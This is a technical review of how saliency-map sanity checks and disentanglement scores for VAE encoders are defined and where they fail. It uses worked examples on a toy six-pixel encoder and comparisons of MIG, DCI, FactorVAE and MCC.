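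Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network does. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of an image was missing. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added. A third task paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation differed visibly from those of a random network and highlighted the relevant object. The evidence consists of example images, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that comparing maps with those of a random network may be too weak a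 test to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the similarity score. Many studies use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch and contains the product

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a patch's mean score, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is near zero and so is the product. A method that returned pure noise would therefore do extremely well on the test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass.

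Binder and colleagues also object to randomising a network from the top down. If the first layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map should give that pixel a low score in both cases, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients at predicting which patches would change the output when blurred.

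*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a method's success on one network doesn't guarantee success on another. The paper tested four methods on networks that draw boxes around objects. Some of the maps explained the horizontal coordinate of a box's edge, which resembles a latent dimension more than a class score does because it is a continuous number. The paper rated how much the maps changed, using six visual criteria. All four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On a third, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. The ratings are subjective and come from 15 sampled detections.

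The newest studies still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among others, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately leaves out SSIM. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes an image classifier with a built-in attribution map, the result depended heavily on the choice of score. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure, but their rank correlation was negative and their top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give.

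That discrepancy matters especially for diffuse maps. If two unrelated maps have positive scores with mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). When the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, the similarity is about 0.96. So any two diffuse maps of absolute scores will look nearly identical by this measure, whatever the encoders learned.

### The matching control for a latent dimension

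*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) maps the distance between the latent vectors of two inputs, such as photographs of a bee and a fly. Shuffling the weights of individual layers or runs of layers produced maps that correlated with the originals at between −0.10 and 0.30. The maps clearly depended on the weights, but they explain a whole latent vector rather than its individual dimensions.

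For one latent dimension, the matching control is the same map from an untrained encoder. The test with shuffled labels has no direct counterpart for a VAE, which trains without labels. The control would go as follows:

1. Keep the encoder's architecture and replace all its weights with random ones, including those in the lowest layers.
2. Compute the map of a latent dimension for the same image, with the same method and baseline.
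3. Repeat this for every latent dimension and for many random sets of weights.
4. Compare the trained dimension's map with the whole collection, using signed scores and a rank correlation.

The third step is necessary because latent dimensions are numbered arbitrarily. The third dimension of an untrained encoder has no special connection to the third dimension of the trained one, so comparing only those two could give either result by chance.

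If the trained map looks like a typical member of the collection, it gives no evidence about what the dimension learned. The dimension might still be perfectly disentangled, since an untrained network can highlight the right pixels for the wrong reason. If the trained map stands out, training has changed it, but that alone does not show which factor the dimension encodes. Sarpong and Commey likewise consider the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient when applied to classifiers.

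In a related check, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared encoders trained on MNIST's handwritten digits to reconstruct the images, remove noise, fill in missing pixels or classify the digits. The whole-vector maps of any two encoders correlated at between 0.31 and 0.44, which the researchers describe as similar to the agreement between where two people look in an image. The maps therefore depended considerably on the training task. The remaining agreement is harder to interpret, because the method was Gradient SHAP, whose multiplier puts the digit into every map. Testing untrained encoders would show how much agreement the digit produces on its own.

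### Whether the highlighted pixels move the latent vector

A map could pass the randomisation test and still highlight pixels that the encoder barely uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar checked for this by masking. They ranked the pixels by their whole-vector scores, replaced the M highest-ranked pixels with those of a baseline image, and measured how far the latent vector moved:

shift = ‖f(x) − f(x with the top M pixels replaced)‖.

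The tests used three encoders: one from a denoising autoencoder for MNIST, one from an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and one trained contrastively on small colour photographs. In all three, masking pixels or time steps in order of importance moved the latent vector sharply at first, then more slowly. Masking the same number at random moved it much less. Integrated gradients found the most influential pixels or time steps in each case.

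In a further test on MNIST, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from the data set and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Its loss rose more than when they removed random pixels. Retraining lets the network adapt to the masked images, so the test avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, which affects both occlusion and masking without retraining.

However, random pixels are an easy standard to beat on MNIST. Most of an MNIST image is black, and the baseline was also black, so masking a random pixel usually changes nothing. An edge detector would probably beat random selection too, because it would pick pixels on or near the digit. A stricter comparison would rank the pixels by brightness or by the map of an untrained encoder. This objection is weaker for the photographs, where the baseline was a blurred copy of the image.

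The test also concerns the whole latent vector. In the six-pixel image above, setting one pair of pixels to zero at a time changes the outputs as follows:

| Pair set to zero | Change in encoder A (a, b, g) | Change in encoder B (u, v, g) | Shift in either encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | −2.5, 0, 0 | −1.77, −1.77, 0 | 2.5 |
| middle | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.71, 0, −0.5 | 0.87 |
| last | 0, −1.5, 0 | −1.06, 1.06, 0 | 1.5 |

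The shifts are identical because encoder B only rotates encoder A's outputs. The masking test can therefore confirm that a whole-vector map finds influential pixels, but it can't distinguish a disentangled encoder from a mixed one.

Recording the change in each dimension separately does reveal a difference when the first or last pair is masked. But several dimensions may change even when the encoder is disentangled. For example, setting the middle pair to zero gives exactly the image that a = 2.5, b = 1.5 and g = 0 would produce, so a disentangled encoder should change all three outputs.

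### Whether disentangled dimensions have distinct maps

Crabbé and van der Schaar then asked whether people could identify the factor behind each latent dimension from its map. They trained two kinds of VAE designed for disentanglement, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE. The TC-VAE applies the weight β only to a penalty on statistical dependence between latent dimensions.

They trained the models on MNIST, with three latent dimensions, and on dSprites, with six. dSprites contains 737,280 images of a single white shape on a black background, which vary in the shape's type, size, rotation and horizontal and vertical position. For each data set, they trained 20 models for each value of β (1, 5 and 10), or 120 models in all.

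For each model, they computed Gradient SHAP maps of the latent means against a black baseline. They then took the Pearson correlation r_jk between the scores for dimensions j and k, over images and pixels, and averaged it over all pairs:

r = (1/(d(d − 1))) · Σ_{j≠k} r_jk.

A low value of r means that different dimensions have different maps. If disentanglement separates the maps, r should fall as β rises.

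On MNIST, r fell only slightly as β rose, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.15 between the two. On dSprites, the maps became more alike as β rose, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

They also examined the maps of the model with the lowest r on each data set, which were the most distinct and should have been the easiest to read. For MNIST this model was a β-VAE with β = 10. For dSprites it was a TC-VAE with β = 1, which has the same loss as an ordinary VAE and so no extra pressure to disentangle.

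Even these maps were difficult to interpret, in three ways:

- A dimension could have strong scores for one image and almost none for a similar image.
- The location of the scores could change completely between similar images. One dSprites dimension had its scores in the interior of a square in one image and only along the edges of a square in another.
- Several dimensions could have high scores on the same part of an image.

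Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the result by noting that different factors can affect the same pixels in an image. A shape's position and size both affect where its edges lie, so two perfectly separate dimensions could both depend on the edges. Zheng and colleagues likewise allow the sets of pixels that different factors affect to overlap, or even one set to lie inside another.

A second measure in their appendix gives a slightly different result. For each pixel, they calculated each dimension's share of the total absolute score and took the entropy of those shares. The entropy is zero if only one dimension responds to the pixel and ln d if all d dimensions respond equally. It fell as β rose, with rank correlations of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites, but stayed fairly close to its maximum. Fewer dimensions were strongly sensitive to each pixel, although most pixels still affected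 several. Inactive dimensions alone could cause this fall, because their scores shrink towards zero while the other dimensions' maps continue to overlap.

### How far the β experiment can be trusted

The main weakness is that the analysis relates map correlation to β, which is only a proxy for disentanglement, and not to a disentanglement score for each model. Higgins and colleagues needed very different values of β for different data sets, and a β that is too high makes dimensions inactive. The Pearson correlation also ignores the size of the scores, so the faint map of an inactive dimension counts as much as any other. A direct test would score all 120 dSprites models for disentanglement and check whether the higher-scoring ones had more distinct maps. This would be possible because dSprites includes the true factors, which MNIST lacks.

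The choice of data also favours overlapping maps. With a black baseline, the multiplier in Gradient SHAP gives every black pixel a score of zero, so on dSprites every map must lie within the same white shape. Yona and Greenfeld identified this problem in tests on single digits. The maps might overlap less if the scenes had several objects or if the multiplier were left out.

Another problem is that Crabbé and van der Schaar define r using signed scores. A latent dimension has no preferred sign, so a correlation of 0.8 between two maps could equally well have been −0.8. Positive and negative correlations can therefore cancel when averaged over pairs, which hides overlap between the maps.

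These objections weaken the evidence that more disentangled models have more similar maps. But the idea that distinct maps are a sign of disentanglement still fails, even in the six-pixel example. The gradient maps for the two objects in encoder A, (½, ½, −½, −½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −½, −½, ½, ½), correlate at 0.5 because both dimensions subtract the background. The maps for u and v in encoder B correlate at 0, although each dimension mixes both objects. With absolute values, the correlations are −0.5 for A and −1 for B, so the mixed encoder again appears to have the more distinct maps.

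### Training a model to have separate maps

Liu and colleagues approached the matter from the other direction. They made separate maps a goal of training and checked whether disentanglement improved. Their attention disentanglement loss takes the Grad-CAM maps A and B of two latent dimensions and computes

L_AD = 2 · Σ min(A_pq, B_pq) / Σ (A_pq + B_pq),

where both sums run over all positions (p, q). The loss is 0 if the maps do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. They added it, with a weight λ, to the loss of FactorVAE, another VAE that penalises dependence between latent dimensions.

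On dSprites, the best model with the new loss reached a disentanglement score of about 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. FactorVAE alone reached about 0.82 with a similar reconstruction error, and the best β-VAE reached 0.73. In the example images, the maps of the two most responsive dimensions overlapped under FactorVAE but lay in different parts of the image with the new loss.

The scores are better evidence than the pictures. Training rewarded the model for separating exactly these maps, so the pictures mainly confirm that the optimisation worked. The disentanglement score was not part of the training loss, so its rise suggests that the loss did something useful. But the comparison uses each method's best results on one data set, and typical runs may differ by less.

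The result is compatible with that of Crabbé and van der Schaar, because raising β and penalizing overlap are different interventions. The six-pixel example suggests why the penalty might help. Encoders A and B have outputs with the same distribution, so a penalty on statistical dependence is the same for both, but L_AD differs. If only positive gradients count, as in Grad-CAM, L_AD is 0 for a and b, whose maps do not overlap, and 0.67 for u and v.

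In that example the two objects occupy different pixels. When two factors share pixels, as position and size do on dSprites, the same loss penalises a correct encoder for using the same edges for both. It may make the dimensions depend on different parts of the shape, which would separate the maps without making them easier to name.

### Maps from reinforcement-learning encoders

Pictures of distinct maps also appear in work on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that control simulated bodies from camera images. During training, an object's colour was a misleading clue to its build, with one version blue 95% of the time and the other green 95% of the time.

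Dunion and colleagues penalised the information that each latent dimension shares with all the others once its own previous value and the agent's last action are known. Simply requiring the dimensions to be independent would not work here, because colour and build are correlated. They call the method CMID and added it to an existing learning algorithm, SVEA.

One test of disentanglement used integrated gradients to map which parts of the image affected each of the encoder's 56 latent dimensions, in a task where a cart balances a pole. In the SVEA encoder, a single dimension's map covered many parts of the image. With CMID, some dimensions had maps concentrated on the pole's length, which distinguishes the two versions of the object.

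The maps used a black baseline and absolute values, the combination most likely to show the image's own outlines. But both encoders received the same image and treatment, so the image alone can't explain the difference between them. A larger problem is that the evidence is visual. Dunion and colleagues reject the usual disentanglement scores because those assume independent factors, but they controlled the simulator, so they could have changed only the pole's length and counted how many of the 56 dimensions changed.

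The agents' performance is firmer evidence that the encoder had improved. When the link between colour and build was reversed after training, agents averaged a reward of 746 on the pole task with CMID and 233 without it. An agent could earn the higher reward by relying less on colour, even if the pole's length remained spread over several dimensions.

Papers on more recent encoders include similar maps. Jun and colleagues show the cross-attention map of each latent unit on three image data sets, but these maps describe the generator, not the encoder. *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (2024) splits an agent's representation into a part shared by all cameras and a part private to each, and finds that the maps for the two parts highlight different things. It includes the maps only "for completeness", citing a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that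 attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

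## How disentanglement is defined and scored

Dunion and colleagues could have varied one factor and recorded which latent dimensions changed, without using an attribution map. This test requires a definition of disentanglement exact enough to compute.

Disentanglement was originally an informal idea. Bengio and colleagues observed that factors tend to vary independently across the data, and that only a few change at a time in a sequence of real-world inputs, but they left open how to turn this into a training objective. Researchers still usually judged the results by visual inspection when Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed a numerical alternative in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) wrote that there was still no widely accepted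 formal definition. They described the common intuition that a change in one factor should change one thing in the representation.

### Three properties

That intuition combines several requirements. Eastwood and Williams separated them, and Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) did so independently in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*. The first column below lists Ridgeway and Mozer's names for the requirements.

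| Property | Requirement | Eastwood and Williams's name | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | each latent dimension depends on at most one factor | disentanglement | fails, because u depends on a and b |
| Compactness | each factor sits in one dimension, or very few | completeness | fails, because a affects u and v |
| Explicitness | a simple model recovers every factor from the vector | informativeness | holds |

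For single latent dimensions, "disentangled" means modular, and an encoder can be modular without being compact or explicit. An encoder that outputs (a, a, b, g) is modular but not compact, because two dimensions encode a. An encoder that outputs only g is also modular but encodes neither object, which is why Ridgeway and Mozer measure explicitness alongside modularity.

"Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss" (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) argues that the definition of disentanglement should not include compactness, the requirement that each factor be encoded in only one or a few dimensions. For example, an object's orientation can be encoded compactly as an angle θ between 0° and 360°, but this puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps similar orientations close together but needs a second dimension. The paper also argues that forcing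 a network to find a minimal code can trap training in poor solutions.

They concede that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret, and the same example shows why. Each dimension of the pair depends only on the angle, but neither determines it, since cos θ, for example, is the same at 60° and 300°. Someone who knows that a dimension depends only on orientation therefore still can't tell the orientation from that dimension's value alone.

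Explicitness depends on what counts as a simple model. Ridgeway and Mozer use a linear classifier. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, instead measure how complex a model must be to read out the factors.

Researchers sometimes also require the latent dimensions to be statistically independent. This requirement is separate from alignment and conflicts with it when the factors are correlated. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove that making the dimensions uncorrelated can lower but never raise the best achievable correlation between dimensions and factors. If the brightnesses of the two objects in the six-pixel example had a correlation of 0.6, Encoder A's outputs would match them perfectly but would also have a correlation of 0.6. By their formulas, each output in the best uncorrelated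 pair would have a correlation of only 0.95 with its own object's brightness and 0.32 with the other's.

### The symmetry definition

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists two recognised definitions of disentanglement, the intuitive one and one based on group theory. The group theory definition comes from *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), which starts from changes to the world instead of a list of factors.

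Their example is a grid on which a single object can move up, down, left or right and change colour around a circle of hues. If the object leaves one side of the grid, it reappears on the opposite side. These changes form a group in the mathematical sense, which means that they can be combined and undone. The group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Each subgroup changes one aspect of the world and leaves the others alone.

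Write f(w) for the latent vector of the image that the world produces in state w. The representation is disentangled, for a given split of the group into G₁ × … × G_n, if three conditions hold:

1. Every change t to the world has a counterpart that acts on latent vectors.
2. Changing the world and then encoding gives the same result as encoding and then applying the counterpart: f(t·w) = t·f(w).
3. The latent space splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Z_n, and the changes in G_i affect only Z_i.

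In the linear version of the definition, each change must also multiply the latent vector by a matrix. For the grid, one solution represents horizontal position x, out of N positions, by the pair cos(2πx/N) and sin(2πx/N). Moving one step to the right then rotates this pair by 360/N degrees, including when the step wraps around the edge. Vertical position and colour work the same way, so the three factors take up six latent dimensions.

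Higgins and colleagues also trained a VAE on pictures of such a grid. The VAE used one dimension for each of the three factors, which approximately satisfies the general definition. But it didn't preserve the wrap-around, so a single step across the edge of the grid became a jump from one end of the latent dimension to the other.

Under this definition, a subspace can have several dimensions and need not line up with the individual latent dimensions, so encoder B is disentangled. Brightening the first object moves the latent vector along one diagonal of the u-v plane, and brightening the second moves it along the other. The two diagonals and the g axis are three subspaces that each respond to one factor. The symmetry definition is thus about latent directions, and a representation can satisfy it even if most of its individual dimensions are mixed.

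The definition also does not specify which split of the group to use. If we treat all changes of position as one subgroup, the grid has two factors instead of three. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some splits mix position with colour, but assume that the structure of the world makes one split natural. They suggest that an agent could discover this split by acting and observing what stays the same, but leave the method to future work.

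### The identifiability definition, and where the two disagree

The other formal definition compares latent values with factor values. Let s₁, …, s_K be the true factors, and consider the function that turns them into the latent vector by generating the image and encoding it. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, distinguish three standard forms this function can take when there are as many latent dimensions as factors:

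- Reordering and rescaling: each z_j is a constant times one factor, and each factor appears once.
- Elementwise: each z_j is a smooth, invertible function of one factor, such as its cube.
- Affine: z = As + c, where A is any invertible matrix and c is a constant vector.

In the strictest sense, an encoder is disentangled if it recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling. Encoder A meets this definition, but Encoder B does not, because it recovers the factors only up to an affine function. The symmetry definition does not distinguish the two encoders.

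The definitions also give different results for the orientation θ of an object on a flat surface. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) satisfies the symmetry definition and its linear version, but fails the identifiability definition because neither number is a rescaled copy of θ.

Conversely, an encoder of three-dimensional rotation can meet the identifiability definition but not the symmetry definition. Suppose a data set records an object's orientation as three angles, for turns about the x, y and z axes in that order. An encoder that outputs exactly those three numbers meets the identifiability definition. But no encoder can separate the three turns under the symmetry definition, because the group of rotations does not split into three independent parts. Turns about different axes do not commute. For example, if an arrow points along the z axis, a quarter turn about x followed by a quarter turn about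 y leaves it pointing along the negative y axis, while the opposite order leaves it pointing along the positive x axis.

Higgins and colleagues conclude that all three rotations belong in a single subspace, which an encoder can still separate from colour. A single subspace is better for predicting the effect of a further rotation, which can change all three recorded angles at once. Three separate angles work well for recording an object's pose in an agreed convention. If no latent dimension tracks rotation about the x axis, the fault may therefore be in the list of factors rather than in the encoder.

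Researchers have used the symmetry definition less for scoring. The common scores compare latent dimensions with a list of factors. According to *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020), the symmetry definition initially came with no practical method for learning representations that satisfy it. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) offers a way to measure the linear version.

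### Scores that hold a factor fixed

Some scores require control over how the images are made, including an early one proposed in the β-VAE paper. A program picks a factor, generates pairs of images that share its value, and averages the absolute differences between their latent vectors. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

Kim and Mnih introduced the FactorVAE score to fix weaknesses in that procedure. Locatello and colleagues implement it as follows:

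1. Encode 10,000 random images, compute the variance of each latent dimension, and discard any dimension whose variance is below 0.05.
2. Choose a factor s_k and generate 64 images that share one value of it while the other factors vary.
3. Find the dimension that varies least in this batch, relative to its usual variance: j* = argmin_j Var_batch(z_j) / Var(z_j).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 10,000 batches. For each dimension, note which fixed factor most often made it the least variable, and assign the dimension to that factor.
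5. Generate 5,000 new batches. The score is the share of batches in which the factor assigned to dimension j* is the one that was fixed.

In encoder A, fixing a factor reduces the variance of its own dimension to zero, so the score is 1. In encoder B, fixing either factor a or factor b halves the variance of both u and v, so the procedure identifies these two factors correctly only half the time. It always identifies g correctly, so the score is (½ + ½ + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

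The FactorVAE score mainly measures modularity. Ridgeway and Mozer say that it also measures compactness, but its majority vote can assign several dimensions to one factor, so an encoder isn't penalized for representing the same factor in two dimensions.

The interventional robustness score (IRS), from Suter and colleagues, measures how far the other factors can push a dimension while one factor stays fixed. For dimension z_j and factor s_k, in the version that Locatello and colleagues describe, it is

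The interventional robustness score, IRS_jk, is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the largest shift in z_j that other factors cause while factor k is fixed at s_k, averaged over the values of s_k. The denominator is the largest shift in z_j when no factor is fixed.

Each shift is the distance from the average value of z_j under the same condition. Normal variables have no maximum, so we limit every factor in the six-pixel example to the range −2 to 2. When a is fixed, b can shift u = (a + b)/√2 by at most 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. When no factor is fixed, the largest shift is 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. The score for u is 1 − 1.41/2.83 = 0.5, and v has the same score. The score for g is 1, so the mean over the three dimensions is 0.67. Encoder A scores 1 because other factors do not shift its dimensions at all.

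### Scores that start from a table

The remaining scores need only a sample of images with known factor values. Most start with a table of how strongly each latent dimension relates to each factor and reduce it to one number. Locatello and colleagues treat the choice of table and the way of summarizing it as separate, and combine the table from one score with the summary method from another.

For encoder B, fit a linear model that predicts each factor from the three outputs. Since a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, the absolute coefficients are:

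| | a | b | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| v | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because every variable here has variance 1 and the outputs are uncorrelated, these are also the absolute correlations between outputs and factors. A single large entry indicates modularity in a row and compactness in a column. Encoder A's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

**Mutual information gap (MIG).** The mutual information I(z_j; s_k) is the amount by which knowing z_j reduces uncertainty about s_k, and the entropy H(s_k) is the total uncertainty. For each factor, the score takes the gap between the most informative dimension and the runner-up:

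MIG = (1/K) · Σ_k [I(z_j₁; s_k) − I(z_j₂; s_k)] / H(s_k),

where j₁ and j₂ are those two dimensions for factor s_k. Locatello and colleagues estimate the quantities from 10,000 images by sorting the values into 20 bins. This is a measure of compactness, because a factor that two dimensions share equally has no gap.

For two normal variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r²). In encoder B, u and v each have a correlation of 0.71 with a, so each has mutual information of −½ ln(½) ≈ 0.35 nats with a. Because these values are equal, the gap for a is zero, and so is the gap for b. With binned values the gap for g is about 1, so the average gap is about 0.33. Encoder A should score 1, but Joshi and colleagues found that MIG is below 1 even for a perfect encoder with independent factors.

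**Separated attribute predictability (SAP).** This score replaces mutual information with how well each dimension predicts a factor on its own. For continuous factors it uses R², the share of the factor's variance that a linear model explains:

SAP = (1/K) · Σ_k [R²(s_k from z_j₁) − R²(s_k from z_j₂)].

For encoder B, u and v each explain half the variance of a. The gaps are 0 for a, 0 for b and 1 for g, so their mean is again 0.33.

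**The modularity score.** Ridgeway and Mozer use the same mutual information, m_jk = I(z_j; s_k), but read it along the rows. For each dimension they keep the largest entry, θ_j, and measure what is left:

modularity of z_j = 1 − Σ_k m_jk² / (θ_j² · (K − 1)), where the sum leaves out the largest entry.

For u, the entries are 0.35, 0.35 and 0, so the score is 1 − 0.35²/(0.35² × 2) = 0.5. v also scores 0.5 and g scores 1, so encoder B averages 0.67. Explicitness is the average area under the ROC curve when a logistic regression is trained on the whole vector to recognise each value of each factor.

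**The DCI triple.** Eastwood and Williams's framework gives one score for each of the three properties. A model predicts each factor from the whole latent vector, and R_jk is the importance of dimension z_j for predicting factor s_k. The disentanglement score turns each row into shares, p_jk = R_jk / Σ_k R_jk, and uses entropy to measure how evenly they are spread:

D_j = 1 − H_j / ln K, with H_j = −Σ_k p_jk ln p_jk.

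D_j is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is D = Σ_j w_j D_j, where the weight w_j is row j's share of the table's total. Completeness is calculated the same way from the columns, with ln d replacing ln K as the divisor, where d is the number of latent dimensions. Informativeness is one minus the model's normalised prediction error, averaged over the factors.

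With the table above, the calculation for encoder B is:

1. The shares for u are ½, ½ and 0, so H_u = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and D_u = 1 − 0.693/1.099 ≈ 0.37. The same holds for v.
2. The output g has a single non-zero share, so D_g = 1.
3. The rows sum to 1.41, 1.41 and 1, for a total of 3.83, and the weights are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26.
4. D = 0.37 × 0.37 + 0.37 × 0.37 + 0.26 × 1 ≈ 0.53.

Completeness is also 0.53, because the table is symmetric. Informativeness is 1, because the prediction is exact. Encoder A scores 1 on all three.

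These numbers depend on the model used to estimate the importances. Eastwood and Williams use either a lasso, which is a linear model with a penalty on its coefficients, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Locatello and colleagues use boosted trees. Ridgeway and Mozer prefer their own scores partly because researchers have to choose settings for the DCI models.

**Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** This score pairs each factor with a different latent dimension, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation:

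MCC = (1/K) · max over pairings π of Σ_k |corr(s_k, z_π(k))|.

MCC tests whether an encoder recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling. A version with rank correlations also allows each dimension to be a nonlinear monotonic function of its factor. For encoder B, either way of pairing u and v with a and b gives two correlations of about 0.71, and g adds 1, so MCC = 2.41/3 ≈ 0.80. No other rotation of a and b scores lower, because some pairing always gives correlations of at least 0.71. An MCC of 0.80 can therefore mean that two of the three dimensions are as mixed as a rotation can make them.

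**Linear R².** This score is the average share of each factor's variance that a linear probe explains:

R² = (1/K) · Σ_k [1 − Σ(s_k − ŝ_k)² / Σ(s_k − s̄_k)²],

where ŝ_k is the prediction, s̄_k is the factor's mean and the inner sums run over images. It measures explicitness and tests for recovery up to an affine function. Encoders A and B both score 1.

| Score | Main property | Encoder A | Encoder B |
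|---|---|---|---|
| Linear R² | explicitness | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | one-to-one match | 1 | 0.80 |
| FactorVAE score | modularity | 1 | 0.67 |
| IRS | modularity | 1 | 0.67 |
| Modularity score | modularity | 1 | 0.67 |
| DCI disentanglement | modularity | 1 | 0.53 |
| DCI completeness | compactness | 1 | 0.53 |
| MIG | compactness | about 1 | 0.33 |
| SAP | compactness | 1 | 0.33 |

The same encoder can get anything from 0.33 to 1 depending on the score used, so a figure means little without the name of the score. Real models show similar gaps. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained the cross-attention model of Yang and colleagues ten times on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes. The model averaged 0.92 on the FactorVAE score, 0.83 on DCI disentanglement and 0.22 on MIG. MIG may have been lower because several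 dimensions encoded each factor, which doesn't reduce the other two scores.

Which score people report depends partly on their field. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning, two fields that study when training can recover true factors. They found that 25 papers relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. Each score can also be misleading when its assumptions fail, for instance when factors are correlated.

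### What every score needs

All of these scores require the true factor values. The FactorVAE score and IRS also require new images in which one factor stays fixed, or a data set complete enough to supply them. This is why most results come from data sets such as dSprites and Shapes3D, where a program drew every image from known settings. MPI3D, one of the data sets that Locatello and colleagues used, has real images, but they show a robotic arm under controlled conditions. For ordinary photographs, people can label some properties, such as hats or glasses, but nobody has a complete list of factors.

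If the list of factors is incomplete, an encoder can get a perfect disentanglement score even when one of its outputs mixes two factors. Suppose the labels cover the two objects' brightnesses, a and b, but not the illumination, g, and the encoder outputs (a + g)/√2 and b. DCI disentanglement is 1, because the first output predicts only a among the labelled factors and the second predicts only b. Only half the variance of a is recoverable, so the informativeness score would indicate a problem, but not that an unlisted factor is the cause.

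A list of factors can also include redundant ones. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A latent dimension that tracks temperature also tracks resistance exactly. Whether it counts as encoding one factor or two depends on how people choose to describe the circuit, and Joshi and colleagues point out that we can't determine this from the representation alone.

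## When the scores give the wrong verdict

A score can be wrong about an encoder even when the list of factors is complete. The simplest way to find such errors is to replace the trained encoder with a formula that computes latent values directly from factor values. The formula shows whether the encoder mixes factors, so a score that contradicts it is wrong.

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, constructed three latent dimensions that each combine all three factors. Written with the factors of the six-pixel example, they are:

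- z₁ = 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.5g
- z₂ = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.5g
- z₃ = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.6g

The FactorVAE score was 1, the same as for a perfectly disentangled encoder. The score depends only on which dimension varies least when one factor stays fixed. When factor a stays fixed, z₁ keeps 62% of its usual variance and the other two dimensions keep about 76%. This small difference is enough to identify factor a every time, although b and g account for most of the variance of z₁.

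Scores also disagree about trained encoders. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, trained β-VAEs with 36 different settings on each of two image data sets and ranked them by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were nearly opposite, even for scores meant to measure the same property. Two researchers using different scores could therefore pick different models from the same 36. This experiment can't show which ranking is right, because nobody knows exactly how a trained encoder relates factors to dimensions. The remaining tests in the paper therefore used constructed encoders.

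Joshi and colleagues also used only constructed encoders, with outputs ranging from exact copies of the factors to random numbers. They separately varied how the factors depend on one another, how the encoder combines them, and the number of dimensions and samples. They found four ways common scores fail.

### Correlated factors

MCC is the average correlation between factors and their matched dimensions. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) gives the usual interpretation: "A high MCC means that we recovered the true latents." Joshi and colleagues show that this can be false when the factors are correlated.

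Take a third encoder for the six-pixel images, encoder C, which outputs a + 0.8b, 0.8a + b and g. If the two objects' brightnesses have correlation ρ, the correlation between a and the first output is

(1 + 0.8ρ)/√(1.64 + 1.6ρ),

and b has the same correlation with the second output. The encoder's formula doesn't change with ρ, but its MCC does:

| Correlation between a and b | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
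|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

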